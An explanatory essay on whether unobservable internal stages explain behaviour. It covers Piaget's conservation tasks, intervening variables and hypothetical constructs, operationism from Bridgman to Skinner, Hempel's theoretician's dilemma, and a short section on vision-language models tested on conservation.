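# Can unobservable internal stages explain behaviour? Latent constructs in psychology and AI

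## What does it mean to explain behaviour by a hidden stage?

A latent construct is a property or state, such as intelligence or anxiety, that researchers infer from behaviour because they cannot observe it directly. The main latent construct in artificial intelligence research is capability, which is what an AI model can do under suitable conditions, as distinct from what it did on a given test. A stage is a latent construct that consists of one distinct internal state in an ordered series, and it supposedly produces the characteristic features of a period of development, processing or training. Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether such constructs explain behaviour or only rename it.

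The best-known example comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget (1896–1980). An experimenter shows a four-year-old girl two identical wide glasses with the same amount of water in each, and she agrees that they hold the same. The experimenter pours the water from one into a tall, narrow glass and asks again. She now says the tall glass has more. She has failed a test of conservation, the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes. Developmental psychologists often explain her answer by saying that she is in the preoperational stage.

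Macmillan's *Procedures used to test conservation of liquid quantity, solid quantity, and number* records that most four- and five-year-olds say the taller column has more liquid, a ball of clay gains clay when someone rolls it into a sausage, and a row of objects gains objects when someone spreads it out. In *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts*, Gelman and Baillargeon (1983) noted that many laboratories had replicated such failures and that the dispute was over how to interpret them.

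The psychologist's reply has two possible meanings. It may mean that the girl answers as most children her age do, and that she will probably get the clay question wrong too. This is true and helps predict her next answers, but it only places one answer in a larger pattern without explaining the pattern. Or the reply may mean that the girl lacks some mental ability, and that this lack causes her answers about the water, the clay and the row. The sentence "she said it because she is preoperational" fits either meaning, so a description can be mistaken for an explanation. Similarly, a doctor who says that a patient is hot because he is febrile has classified him without naming a cause, such as a bacterial infection, that the doctor could then test for.

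### Piaget's stages

Piaget divided cognitive development into four stages. In the sensorimotor stage, from birth to about two, infants learn through their senses and movements. In the preoperational stage, from two to seven, children begin to use symbols and play pretend, but cannot yet perform logical operations. EBSCO's *Jean Piaget's theory of cognitive development* gives these ages for the first two stages. In the concrete operational stage, which Simply Psychology's *Conservation (Piaget)* puts at seven to eleven, children reason logically about things in front of them. In the formal operational stage, which begins at about eleven or twelve, they reason from hypotheses.

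In the extract in New Learning Online's *Piaget’s Stages of Child Development*, Piaget defines logical operations as systems of actions that a person has internalised and can reverse in thought. He describes a version of the task with beads. The child puts a blue bead into one container each time she puts a red bead into another, so that the numbers must match, and then pours the red beads into a taller, thinner container. Until about six and a half, she believes that the number of red beads has changed. Some children say there are more because the new container is taller, and others say there are fewer because it is thinner. When Piaget asked where the extra beads had come from, the question surprised them.

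At about seven, children get the answer right. They argue that nothing has been added or taken away, that pouring the beads back would show they are the same, or that the column's greater height makes up for its smaller width. Piaget took these arguments as signs of the operations at work. Before this, at about five and a half to six, children waver. UEFAP's *The Concept of Number*, describing Piaget's liquid experiments, reports that a child in this phase may think the amount stays the same when the experimenter pours the liquid into two smaller glasses but increases when he pours it into three.

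Children also come to conserve different quantities at different ages. Piaget himself reported that they do not conserve number before six or seven, mass before eight or weight before ten. He called this unevenness horizontal décalage (French for a gap or lag). Fischer and Bullock (1984), in *Cognitive Development In School-Age Children*, reviewed the evidence and found the same order with a single lump of clay. Children first understand that its amount stays the same when its shape changes, later that its weight does, and last that its volume does, which the experimenter tests by asking how much water the clay would displace. They concluded that unevenness seems to be the rule in development generally. An eight-year-old can therefore pass one conservation test and fail another with the same clay.

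### Intervening variables and hypothetical constructs

The standard terms for the two meanings of the psychologist's reply come from MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948). Learning theorists of the day argued about what they could legitimately place between a stimulus and a response, and used several terms for it interchangeably. MacCorquodale and Meehl proposed separating two of them. An intervening variable only summarises relations among observed quantities, whereas a hypothetical construct refers to an unobserved entity or process that its users suppose exists, and so goes beyond the observations that support it.

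MacCorquodale and Meehl take their first illustration from physics. To say that a wire has a certain resistance is to say that a given voltage will produce a given current. This is close to an operational definition, which defines a term by the procedure for measuring it. Observations also support statements about electrons, but those statements mean more than any set of observations, because they assert that a certain kind of thing exists. MacCorquodale and Meehl call this excess "surplus meaning", a phrase they borrowed from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

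Surplus meaning changes the logical relation between a term and its evidence. If the voltages and currents are as the physicist states, then the statement about resistance is true. With a hypothetical construct, the inference runs only from the hypothesis to the evidence. From the hypothesis that a gas consists of tiny elastic particles, and a few assumptions about their sizes and distances, one can derive the law PV = K, which states that pressure times volume is constant at a fixed temperature. The truth of this law is necessary but not sufficient for the truth of the particle theory, so the theory cannot be derived from the law.

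The psychological illustration is habit strength, a quantity from the learning theory of Clark Hull. Hull wrote it as

H = M(1 − e^(−kw)) · e^(−jt) · e^(−ut′) · (1 − e^(−iN))

where w is the amount of reward, t the delay before it comes, t′ the interval between stimulus and response, and N the number of rewarded trials; the other letters on the right are constants. An experimenter can set or measure every one of the four variables. MacCorquodale and Meehl took the last bracket, which grows with N, and gave it a name of its own, "cumulative reinforcement". Does cumulative reinforcement really exist? The question comes down to whether responses strengthen with repeated reward in the way that the bracket describes. By regrouping the terms, they pointed out, one could define fifteen alternative and equivalent sets of intervening variables from the same equation, and only convenience could favour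 one set over another. But suppose that a theorist adds that habit strength is a change in the nervous system. The theory could now be false even if every curve fitted the data perfectly.

MacCorquodale and Meehl did not object to theorists taking that risk, but asked them to state openly what they suppose to exist and to make sure it is compatible with what neighbouring sciences already know. Their cautionary example was libido in psychoanalysis. A writer introduces the word as a general name for sexual needs, without claiming that anything else exists. Some pages later, the writer explains symptoms by saying that libido flows, meets a dam, turns into anxiety and retreats into earlier channels. The writer now treats libido as a fluid that causes symptoms, but has given no evidence that it can do so, and the nervous system has no channels to carry such a fluid.

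### One stage, two readings

"Concrete-operational stage" can also be read as an intervening variable. It then means only that a child gives conserving answers on certain tasks, and "preoperational" means that she does not. The word "stage" adds nothing to this. MacCorquodale and Meehl set aside the word "state" for the same reason, since by itself it specifies only that the conditions are internal. Because the stage is defined by the children's answers, no one can accept the answers and deny the stage, and the stage cannot explain the answers.

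Suppose someone asks the psychologist how she knows that the girl is preoperational, and she points to what the girl said about the water. Her explanation is then circular, because it only restates what it was meant to explain. (The psychologist Charles Brainerd made this charge against Piaget's stages in 1978.) She does better if she points to the girl's answers about the clay and the row of objects, because she is then claiming that the answers go together, and they might not have. MacCorquodale and Meehl made a similar point about electric current, which can be measured by the silver it deposits or by the needle it deflects. The agreement between the two methods is a fact about the world that no definition could guarantee.

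Horizontal décalage makes it difficult to explain behaviour by a hidden stage. If an eight-year-old conserves mass but not weight, the two tasks indicate different stages. We could say that the child has one stage for mass and another for weight, but each such division brings the term "stage" closer to a list of the tests the child has passed. Gelman and Baillargeon noted that researchers often use a single conservation task to decide which stage a child has reached, and then relate that stage to some other skill, such as the use of memory strategies. They argued that such findings are hard to interpret because performance on one task is not closely correlated with performance on others.

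Piaget's own view of the stage fits its reading as a hypothetical construct. On this reading, the older child has reversible operations, organised into a structured whole, that produce her correct answers, and the younger child lacks them. This claim has plenty of surplus meaning, and it could be false even if every child answered as Piaget reported. Décalage is less damaging on this reading, because a real structure might affect answers with easy materials earlier than with hard ones. Gelman and Baillargeon observed that Piaget never claimed that all the abilities of a stage emerge at exactly the same time. But allowing for these differences in timing makes it harder to say which pattern of answers would count against the structure.

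The ideal check would be an independent measurement, which detects the hidden factor without using the behaviour it is meant to explain. Answers about the clay and the row of objects do not qualify, because the stage is meant to explain those too. The idea of a hypothetical construct does not rule out such a measurement. For example, Hull supposed that a rat running towards food makes a faint, early fragment of its response to the food, and MacCorquodale and Meehl noted that this process was observable in principle and that some direct evidence for it already existed.

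Without an independent measurement, the defender of a hidden stage has to rely on inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its available rivals. The stage explanation of the girl's answer has at least two rivals. She may have the operations but be distracted by the height of the water, or she may think that an adult who asks the same question twice wants a different answer the second time. Simply Psychology reports that younger children succeed more often when the experimenter asks only once or makes the change look accidental. It is hard to see why the number of questions should matter if the girl lacked the operations altogether. A defender of Piaget can reply that the children who benefit are already on the way to the next stage. This may be right, but testing it would require identifying those children by something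 other than their success on the easier version.

### A model in the child's place

The same two readings are possible when an AI model fails a test and someone says that it lacks the capability. In *Vision Language Models Know Law of Conservation without Understanding More-or-Less*, Luo, Lyu and colleagues (2024) gave Piaget's tasks to five vision-language models, systems that take in pictures and text and reply in text. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 97.44 per cent of the questions correctly when it saw sequences of pictures in which a hand spread out a row of coins, moved a straw, rolled out dough or poured a liquid. It answered 31.22 per cent correctly on single pictures, where it had only to compare the number or length of things in view. The paper uses these two scores to propose two latent constructs, an understanding of reversibility, which it says such models have, and an understanding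 of quantity, which it says they lack.

GPT-4o's high score could also have come from a bias towards answering "the same". The quantity stays the same in all four kinds of sequence, so a program that always gave that answer would have done at least as well. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the earlier paper, added the missing control. It paired 192 videos in which a quantity stays constant with 192 matched videos in which it changes, and put questions about frames from them to 112 models. The models scored between about 20 and 69 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing among the three possible answers and 98.35 per cent for six human participants on a sample of the questions. Models that did better when the quantity stayed constant tended to do worse when it changed (a correlation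 of −0.51), as one would expect if many of them leaned towards "the same".

A further test with 62 of the models makes this hard to doubt. On questions where "the same" was the right answer, the models gave it about 60 per cent of the time when they saw the real pictures, and 85.7 per cent of the time when the researchers replaced the pictures with blank white images. Because the models were right more often without the pictures, their correct answers are poor evidence that they understood what happened to the water.

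Inferring a missing capability from failure needs as much scrutiny as inferring a capability from success. The phrase "cannot reason", in the title of the 2026 paper, is a strong claim about something nobody observed. Luo and colleagues did test some alternative explanations. They gave some models an explicit definition of conservation, varied the number of frames and reworded the questions, but none of this produced balanced performance. These results make it less likely that the models failed because they misunderstood the task, but they don't rule out every other cause. The strongest models in the study, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, so the scores describe that generation.

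Luo and colleagues also took a measurement that Piaget could not take from a child. In one small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they measured how much weight the attention mechanism gave to each frame as the model settled on an answer. The model put more weight on the first frame, before the change, when it wrongly answered "the same" than when it correctly identified the difference. This evidence is separate from the answers themselves, so it is a first step towards independent measurement. However, Luo and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, and they did not alter the attention to see whether the answers would change.

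For the girl with the water, and for nearly all of the 112 models, researchers know the hidden state only through the answers it is meant to explain. A strict follower of the physicist Percy Bridgman, who held that a concept means no more than the operations that measure it, would refuse to infer a hidden state from the answers. MacCorquodale and Meehl thought such a demand too strong, because modern physics could not meet it. But they did not think that the case for electrons justified belief in every hidden entity. They left it to others to work out what a pattern of behaviour must be like to justify belief in a state that only behaviour reveals.

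## Why did operationists demand a measurement for every concept?

Operationism is the view that scientists must define a concept by the operations they use to measure it, or at least tie it to those operations. It began with Percy Bridgman (1882–1961), a Harvard physicist and 1946 Nobel laureate who studied how materials behave under very high pressure. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), the philosopher Hasok Chang traces Bridgman's ideas partly to a practical difficulty in this work. Bridgman reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before, and at those pressures every known gauge broke down. He could not say what pressure he had reached until he had built a new gauge and had some reason to trust it.

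Einstein's special theory of relativity troubled Bridgman even more. He had to teach it at short notice in 1914 and found this distressing. Earlier physicists had assumed that any two events either happen at the same time or do not. Einstein noticed that a procedure for judging whether two events in the same place are simultaneous cannot be used to judge events that are far apart. For distant events, he proposed sending a light beam from each event to the point midway between them and calling the events simultaneous if the beams arrive together. Observers in relative motion can therefore disagree about which distant events are simultaneous.

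Bridgman thought that physicists could have found this gap without any new experiment, by asking how they would judge whether two distant events were simultaneous. He wanted them to ask the same question about all their concepts, and so "render unnecessary the services of the unborn Einsteins".

### Bridgman on length

In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) observed that physicists had begun to realise they could not understand their experiments without examining their fundamental concepts. His main example was length. We measure a table by laying a ruler along it. We might measure a moving street car by jumping aboard with the ruler, but only experiment could tell us whether it matters how we jump or what the ruler is made of. We find the distance to the moon by timing a light signal there and back, but we cannot do this for distant stars, so we rely on a long chain of calculation.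 Bridgman concluded that a star's distance of 100,000 light years is a different kind of thing from a goal post's distance of 100 metres.

He drew from this the general rule that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". If physicists use several sets of operations, they have several concepts, and strictly each should have its own name. He allowed them to keep a single name if two procedures gave the same numbers, within experimental error, wherever both could be used. But he regarded this agreement only as a practical reason for keeping the name, not as proof that the two procedures measured one thing.

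The rule is appealing because it exposes hidden assumptions. People can easily take a word that has a clear use in one domain and apply it in another where nobody has given it a use. Bridgman remarked that the equations of physics let us talk about the inside of an electron even if no measurement could give that talk a meaning.

### From physics into psychology

Edwin Boring (1886–1968), who directed Harvard's psychological laboratory, made a similar claim about intelligence in 1923, four years before Bridgman's book. Critics were asking whether intelligence tests measured what they ought to measure. Boring replied that psychologists must start by defining intelligence as a measurable capacity, "the capacity to do well in an intelligence test". People remember this as the slogan that intelligence is what the tests test. Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, warned against treating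 Boring's view as the same as Bridgman's, and the word "start" does suggest that Boring expected the definition to change. Under this definition, however, intelligence cannot explain a high score, because "She did well because she is intelligent" would mean that she did well because she is able to do well.

Bridgman's book gave psychologists a general method for such arguments. Verhaegh, in *Psychological operationisms at Harvard*, describes an early use of it by H. M. Johnson, a psychologist in Pittsburgh, in 1930. Johnson's target was Fechner's law, which relates the size of a stimulus to the sensation it produces:

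γ = k · log(β/b)

Here β is the size of the stimulus, b is the threshold value and k is a constant. Psychologists usually took γ to be the intensity of the sensation as the person feels it. Johnson pointed out that experimenters have procedures for finding β, b and k, and that γ means only the result of those procedures. Someone who thinks that γ is also the felt intensity, I, has to specify a separate procedure for measuring I and then check whether I = γ. Without that procedure, they are asking whether a defined concept equals an undefined one. Brainerd later made a similar demand for independent measurement of Piaget's stages.

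B. F. Skinner, then a graduate student at Harvard, applied the method to behaviour. He had found that the amount of food N a hungry rat eats in time t follows the law N = Ktⁿ, where K and n are constants. The exponent n stayed between 0.67 and 0.71 even when he changed the rat, the size of the food or the previous day's feeding. With this law, an experimenter can predict how fast a rat will eat without measuring its hunger or examining its nerves. In 1931 Skinner proposed that a reflex is likewise nothing more than "an observed correlation of two events, a stimulus and a response". Earlier definitions had called reflexes involuntary or unconscious, and Skinner thought no operation gave those words a meaning. One goal in his private plan for the next thirty years was to define all psychological concepts operationally.

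Boring supervised Skinner's dissertation and disliked it. He complained that Skinner had given "reflex" an almost bizarre meaning, and he seems to have missed the reason for the new definition. By 1934, Boring was teaching Bridgman's book in a seminar, and Verhaegh shows how two of Boring's students turned it into a theory of psychological measurement. Douglas McGregor argued that every operation comes down to a discrimination. An object is ten centimetres long if an observer can detect no difference between its length and ten centimetres on the scale. On this view, a person who compares two colours does the same kind of thing as a physicist who reads a balance, so psychology can be as objective as physics.

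Stanley Smith Stevens, the other student, made the same claim about discrimination in one of the two 1935 papers that made operationism famous in psychology. Stevens promised a revolution that would end the possibility of revolutions, because psychologists would have a straightforward procedure for defining their concepts. Verhaegh found from Boring's comments on the drafts that Boring had written the phrase about revolutions, along with others among the strongest in the paper.

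The procedure was less straightforward than Stevens promised. Edward Tolman, at Berkeley, wanted an operational definition of a rat's demand for food. He proposed to withhold food for a certain number of hours, then count how often the rat would cross an electrified grid to reach food. A curve relating hours to crossings would then give the rat's demand for food on other occasions, even when its behaviour did not show it. Green objected that the count depends on the rat's tolerance of shock as well as its hunger. If Tolman wanted a purely operational definition, the number of hours without food would have been enough. He needed the grid only because he was interested in an internal process, as he more or less admitted near the end of his career.

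Bridgman rejected most of this. The psychologists valued operations because they were public, whereas he thought each scientist could rely only on operations he had performed and checked himself. By 1936 he had "washed his hands" of Stevens, and in 1953 he told a symposium that he felt he had created a Frankenstein. Verhaegh concludes that the Harvard psychologists mostly used operationism to defend what they were already doing. Boring and Stevens measured sensory discrimination, and their operationism made discrimination the subject matter of psychology. Skinner studied what animals do, and he thought his science would be ready to study discrimination only much later.

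### Skinner's explanatory fictions

Skinner's best-known use of these ideas was his attack on inner causes. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), he compared "he eats" with "he is hungry", and "he plays well" with "he has musical ability". He argued that if we know about the hunger only from the eating, the two statements describe a single set of facts. Using one to explain the other, he said, makes people think they have found a cause and can stop looking. He called such causes explanatory fictions. The preoperational stage would be one if the psychologist's only evidence for it were the girl's answer about the water.

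Skinner had another argument, which applies even when the inner cause is real. Suppose an experimenter deprives an animal of water, the animal becomes thirsty, and it drinks. If deprivation determines thirst and thirst determines drinking, then deprivation determines drinking. A psychologist who wants to predict or control the drinking can study how it depends on deprivation and ignore the thirst.

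This works well for a single chain, but as Neal Miller replied in 1959, thirst has several causes and several effects. An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting salt solution. The thirst can show in how much the rat drinks, how fast it presses a bar for water, or how much bitter quinine it will tolerate in the water. Linking each cause directly to each effect takes nine laws. If thirst is included as an intermediate state, six are enough, three linking the causes to thirst and three linking thirst to its effects. Unlike the nine, the six laws also imply that the three measures of thirst should rise and fall together, whichever cause is at work. If they don't, a single state of thirst is the wrong explanation. An inner state can therefore be justified without being observed, but only if it has more than one cause and more than one effect,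 so a stage that psychologists infer from one task lacks this support.

### The theoretician's dilemma

The philosopher Carl Hempel turned the argument for dropping inner causes into a problem for all of science. He belonged to the tradition of the Vienna Circle, whose members regarded any claim not firmly grounded in observation as speculation, according to Mapping Ignorance's *On theory and observation (1)* (2022). In *The Theoretician’s Dilemma*, Hempel (1958) began with the purpose of laws. A scientist can deduce a further fact E from particular facts C₁, …, Cₖ and general laws L₁, …, Lᵣ, and so predict or explain it. Hempel called this deductive systematisation. He was puzzled that the most successful laws refer to things nobody can directly observe, when their purpose is to connect things we can.

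His first example shows why scientists introduce theoretical terms. "Wood floats on water and iron sinks" mentions only observable things, but it is false, because some wood sinks and a hollow iron sphere can float. We get a better law by introducing specific gravity, s, which is an object's weight, w, divided by its volume, v. A solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. This law covers the heavy wood, the hollow sphere and liquids other than water. The new term makes the law easier to find and state, but since s = w/v, we could state the same law using weights and volumes alone.

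Hempel's dilemma generalises from this case. It has four premises:

1. The purpose of theoretical terms is to establish connections among observable things.
2. The terms of any given theory either serve this purpose or they do not.
3. If they serve it, then the theory leads from some observations to others. A law could state that connection directly, so scientists can drop the terms.
4. If they do not serve it, they are useless, and scientists can drop them anyway.

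Therefore no theory needs its theoretical terms. Skinner's argument about thirst, which Hempel quoted, is a special case of the third premise. The stage theory is another. Suppose every child who conserves water is in the concrete operational stage, and every child in that stage conserves clay. Then every child who conserves water conserves clay, and this law does not mention a stage.

### Craig's theorem and Ramsey sentences

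The third premise is the doubtful one. The middle of a chain with two links is easy to cut out, but it is not obvious that anyone could do the same for a theory as complicated as quantum mechanics. In 1953 the logician William Craig proved that one always can, in a certain sense. If a machine could check a theory's axioms and proofs, and we divide the theory's vocabulary into observational and theoretical terms, then there is another theory, also with axioms that a machine could check, that uses only the observational terms and has exactly the same observational consequences.

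To prove this, we number all the proofs in the original theory. Whenever proof number n ends in a sentence S that contains only observational terms, we make a new axiom that consists of S repeated n times, joined by "and". The new axioms have exactly the same observational consequences as the original theory. The repetition lets us check whether a given sentence is one of these axioms. We count the copies of S and see whether the proof with that number ends in S. If we had just collected all the observational consequences, there might have been no mechanical way to tell whether a sentence belonged in the collection.

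Craig's theorem shows that theoretical terms are not logically necessary for deducing observations from one another, but it does not give scientists a usable replacement theory. The new theory usually has infinitely many axioms, with nothing to organise them, and scientists can produce them only by working through the proofs of the theory they wanted to discard.

Frank Ramsey had suggested a tidier method in 1929, which keeps the structure of the theory but removes the theoretical words. Consider a stage theory with two tasks. Let Sx mean that child x is in the concrete operational stage, Wx that she gives the conserving answer about the water, and Cx that she gives it about the clay. The theory is

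∀x [(Sx → (Wx ∧ Cx)) ∧ (¬Sx → (¬Wx ∧ ¬Cx))]

In words, every child in the stage conserves both and every child outside it conserves neither. To form the Ramsey sentence, we replace S with a variable φ and put "there is some property φ" at the front:

∃φ ∀x [(φx → (Wx ∧ Cx)) ∧ (¬φx → (¬Wx ∧ ¬Cx))]

This now means that there is some property such that every child who has it conserves both water and clay, and every child who lacks it conserves neither. The sentence keeps everything the theory implied about the answers, so a child who conserves water but not clay would refute both the theory and the Ramsey sentence. The Ramsey sentence also keeps the claim that there is a property behind the pattern. It removes the name of the stage and whatever else the name suggested, such as Piaget's idea that the property consists of reversible mental operations.

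Hempel thought that Ramsey sentences did not get rid of hidden entities, because they still assert that something exists. In this example, though, the assertion is very weak. If every child conserves both or neither, then "gives the conserving answer about the water" is a property that fits φ, so the Ramsey sentence would be true even if no child had a hidden stage. Max Newman raised a general version of this difficulty in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's account of our knowledge of the physical world. A psychologist who means more than this must add that φ is an internal state, or that it causes the answers, which brings back the surplus meaning that the Ramsey sentence removed.

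### Hempel's reply

Hempel escaped the dilemma by rejecting its assumption that theories serve only to deduce observations from one another. Theories also support conclusions that are merely probable, which he called inductive systematisation. Suppose that Johnny has never had measles and has just been in close contact with his sister, who has it. If 92 per cent of such children fall ill, we can expect that Johnny will too, although we cannot deduce it.

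Theoretical terms can connect observations inductively even if they don't connect them deductively. Hempel's example was white phosphorus, which he treated as a theoretical term. White phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oil and ether, burns the skin, and catches fire at 30°C. Each of these statements gives a sign of white phosphorus but leaves open whether other substances have it too, so we cannot deduce one sign from the others. But if a chemist's sample has the smell, dissolves in those liquids and burns the skin, the chemist will conclude that it is probably white phosphorus and will therefore probably catch fire at 30°C.

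The stage theory works the same way if we weaken it. Suppose it implies only that a child in the concrete operational stage conserves water, clay and number, and nothing about children outside the stage. Any pattern of answers is then consistent with the theory, because the child could be outside the stage. Craig's method would therefore leave us with only logical truths. The Ramsey sentence would be trivially true, since φ could be a property that no child has. Yet the theory still gives us a reason to expect that a girl who conserves water and clay will also conserve number. Both methods of removing the stage would lose this prediction.

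An operationist could answer that we don't need the stage for the prediction either. We can record how many of the children who conserve water and clay also conserve number, and predict from that. This is a good answer where such records exist. Hempel's reply is more convincing for a task that no child has tried yet, because the theory may still lead us to expect success when there are no records. But his reply establishes only that the term "stage" is useful, not that children have stages. Hempel later lost confidence in the general account of theories that the essay relied on. Lutz, in *On Hempel on Hempel*, quotes him as calling it "misleading in several respects".

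### Objections to strict operationism

If every procedure defines its own concept, it is hard to say why agreement between procedures matters. The philosopher L. J. Russell raised this objection in 1928, and Green retells it. A thermometer in someone's mouth and a ruler on his chest may both read 37, but nobody thinks the match means anything. On Bridgman's strict view, a match between a ruler measurement and a triangulation should mean no more. The view also sets no limit on how finely concepts divide, since two rulers, two people with the same ruler, or one person using it in two places would all count as different operations. Hempel complained in 1966 that science would end up with endless concepts of length and temperature and lose any hope of a simple, unified account of nature.

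Chang partly defends Bridgman. Critics assume that there is a single thing called length, but Bridgman thought that someone had to show this first. Piaget's conservation tasks support Bridgman's caution. A child may pass one and fail another, so it was reasonable to doubt from the start that they measure one thing. But when two procedures do agree, the agreement needs an explanation, which a strict operationist cannot give.

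No finite set of operations can exhaust a concept, either. Suppose that we define a preoperational child as one who fails the water task if someone gives it to her. In elementary logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. An untested girl would therefore count as preoperational, and by the same reasoning as concrete operational. Rudolf Carnap found this problem with terms such as "soluble", and in 1936 he gave up complete definitions in favour of partial ones, which he called reduction sentences. A reduction sentence fixes what the term means for the children we test and leaves its meaning open for the rest, so we can add other tests later. Hempel called this the openness of meaning, and Green explains that without it there would be nothing left to discover about whatever the term refers to. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his claim about synonymy was "obviously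 going too far when taken out of context". Skinner wrote that it "cannot be taken literally", in a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*.

The most important objection to operationism for latent constructs is that it implies a measurement could never be mistaken. As the philosopher Donald Gillies stressed, if the method defines the concept, the method is valid by definition. Psychologists could not ask whether a test has construct validity, which roughly means whether it measures what its name suggests. If "understands conservation" just meant a high score on the picture sequences that Luo and colleagues used in 2024, GPT-4o's score would have settled whether it understood conservation, and nobody could have sensibly asked whether a bias had produced the score.

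The history of temperature shows how people do find fault with a measure. The potter Josiah Wedgwood (1730–1795) wanted to know how hot his kilns were, but mercury boils and glass melts at such temperatures. He instead made a scale from how much pieces of clay shrank in the heat. He later converted it to Fahrenheit, using the expansion of silver, and put his air furnace at 21,877°F. The chemist John Frederic Daniell replied that this kind of figure had to be wrong. Anyone who had worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, but Wedgwood's numbers put its melting point four and a half times higher than a red heat. A strict operationist could say that only the conversion was wrong, since the clay scale had defined a temperature of its own. But Wedgwood and his customers wanted the conversion, and Daniell could correct the numbers, because they all believed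 that kilns and kettles differ in the same property.

It is also unclear what counts as an operation. The physicist Henry Margenau argued to Bridgman that the demand is trivial if operations include calculation and thought, because almost any concept then has some operation behind it. But if operations include only what people do with instruments in a laboratory, the demand rules out too much. The problem is acute in psychology, where operations involve talking to people. The water task consists partly of a question and an answer, yet the operationists distrusted people's reports about their own minds and had wanted to exclude them.

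### Operational definitions as provisional tools

Few philosophers now defend operationism as a theory of meaning, but several defend what the operationists did in practice. Chang treats operations as a careful way of extending a concept to new conditions. People had good reasons to think that a kiln has a temperature before anyone could measure it. More fuel makes it hotter, and a hot object cools when it touches a cold one, just as at ordinary temperatures. These links are rough, but scientists can test a proposed measure against them, as Daniell did. On Chang's reading, operational definitions are meant to give a theory more observable consequences. If scientists can measure a concept separately from others, they have more ways to find out whether a theory is wrong.

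Uljana Feest, a philosopher at Leibniz University Hannover, makes a similar case about psychology in *Operationism in Psychology* (2025). Her main example is memory, which she explained to the editor of *The Psychologist* (Sutton, 2025, *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*). In a priming test, psychologists look for effects of something a person saw earlier without asking whether she remembers it. People could do well on priming tests while doing badly on ordinary tests of recall and recognition, so psychologists suggested that there was a separate kind of memory, implicit memory. They knew very little about it at first, but defining it as whatever priming tests reveal gave them a way to study it. What they learned could then lead them to other tests and a better definition.

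Feest thinks that Stevens, Tolman and Clark Hull used their definitions in much the same way, and that most operationists never believed that a psychological state is nothing but a test result. Green had seen the same gap between Tolman's stated views and his practice, but took it as evidence of confusion. Feest's reading seems to fit the experiments better. Tolman's grid is a reasonable first attempt to study hunger, though it makes little sense as a definition of it. Green's complaint is more justified where operationists claimed in print that they were only summarising behaviour.

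In *Respectful Operationalism* (2021), Elina Vessonen allows psychologists to define a concept by a test, provided they show that the definition is useful and respects what people ordinarily mean by the word. This would rule out calling a reaction-time test a test of wisdom, however reliable it was.

All three views would let a psychologist begin by defining the concrete operational stage as success on the water task. She could then test whether children who pass it also pass other tasks, and change the definition if they do not. The risk is that she never checks. Gelman and Baillargeon complained, in effect, that studies assigning children to a stage on the basis of one task had made a provisional definition permanent.

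### Is the notion of a hypothetical construct unintelligible?

Some behaviour analysts, who continue Skinner's tradition, have recently made a new argument against hypothetical constructs. The dispute began with internal clocks, which some psychologists propose to explain how animals time their responses. Earlier critics had argued that such clocks do psychology more harm than good. The newer critics argue that the debate itself makes no sense. Psychologists explain hypothetical constructs as entities that nobody can observe, in contrast to behaviour, which people can. The idea is therefore only as clear as the distinction between the observable and the unobservable, and philosophers of science have argued against this distinction since the 1960s. Grover Maxwell, for example, pointed out in 1962 that we can look at things through a window, spectacles, binoculars or a microscope, and that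 there is no obvious point in this series at which observing stops. If the distinction fails, the newer critics conclude, psychologists should stop talking about hypothetical constructs.

The premise about Maxwell's series is plausible, but the conclusion does not follow, because a distinction can be vague and still be clear enough to use, as the one between children and adults is. Hempel admitted that his division between observational and theoretical terms was vague, but noted that his questions did not depend on exactly where the line fell. MacCorquodale and Meehl did not need a sharp line either, because they asked whether a term has surplus meaning, not whether anyone could ever observe what it refers to. The claim that the girl lacks reversible operations would mean the same thing even if a brain scanner could detect such operations next year. Maxwell himself used his series to argue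 that theoretical entities are as real as any others, which is not a reason to stop talking about them.

The argument does apply to psychologists who use the word "construct" carelessly. *Rhetoric of psychological measurement theory and practice* documents how the word sometimes means a concept or theory and sometimes the real thing the theory is about. A psychologist who confuses the two may think that defining a stage is enough to show that children have it. But behaviour analysts who avoid the word still face the problem. *On the role of theory in behavior analysis* argues that behaviour analysts' own constructs are hypothetical too, because behaviour analysts use them to extend findings to new sets of variables.

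Machado, Guilhardi and colleagues (2020) suggest a more practical policy in *Rules of Conduct for Behavior Analysts in the Presence of Hypothetical Constructs*. They advise fellow behaviour analysts to tolerate a construct that someone has proposed for good reason, and to take both the idea and its predictions seriously. The analysts should then build their own model that covers some of the same findings, and compare the two.

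## When does the best explanation justify belief in a hidden cause?

Psychologists with a hypothetical construct and a rival to it need some way of choosing between them. Many philosophers think they should believe whichever hypothesis would, if true, best explain the evidence. People often reason this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of someone who knows that Tim and Harry ended their friendship after a terrible row, hears that they have just been out jogging together, and concludes that they have made up. The evidence does not guarantee this conclusion, and it could be undermined by learning that Tim and Harry are former business partners who still have money to discuss, since they may have combined a meeting with their exercise.

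### From Peirce to Lipton

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) called this kind of reasoning abduction. In 1903 he described it in three steps. We notice a surprising fact, C. If A were true, C would not be surprising. So we have reason to suspect that A is true. Peirce was mainly interested in how scientists arrive at hypotheses, and a reason to suspect that A is true is only a reason to investigate A.

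Gilbert Harman, a philosopher at Princeton, introduced the name "inference to the best explanation" in 1965 and drew a stronger conclusion. In a passage that opens a chapter of *Inferring and Explaining*, he says we infer that a hypothesis is true if it would explain the evidence better than any other hypothesis would. We therefore have to know what the alternatives are and reject them. Harman later admitted in *Competition for Evidential Support* that nobody had worked out when two hypotheses compete. Hypotheses can compete without contradicting each other. For example, the girl who says the tall glass has more water could both lack reversible operations and misunderstand why the experimenter asks twice. But either would explain her answer, so evidence for one weakens the case for the other.

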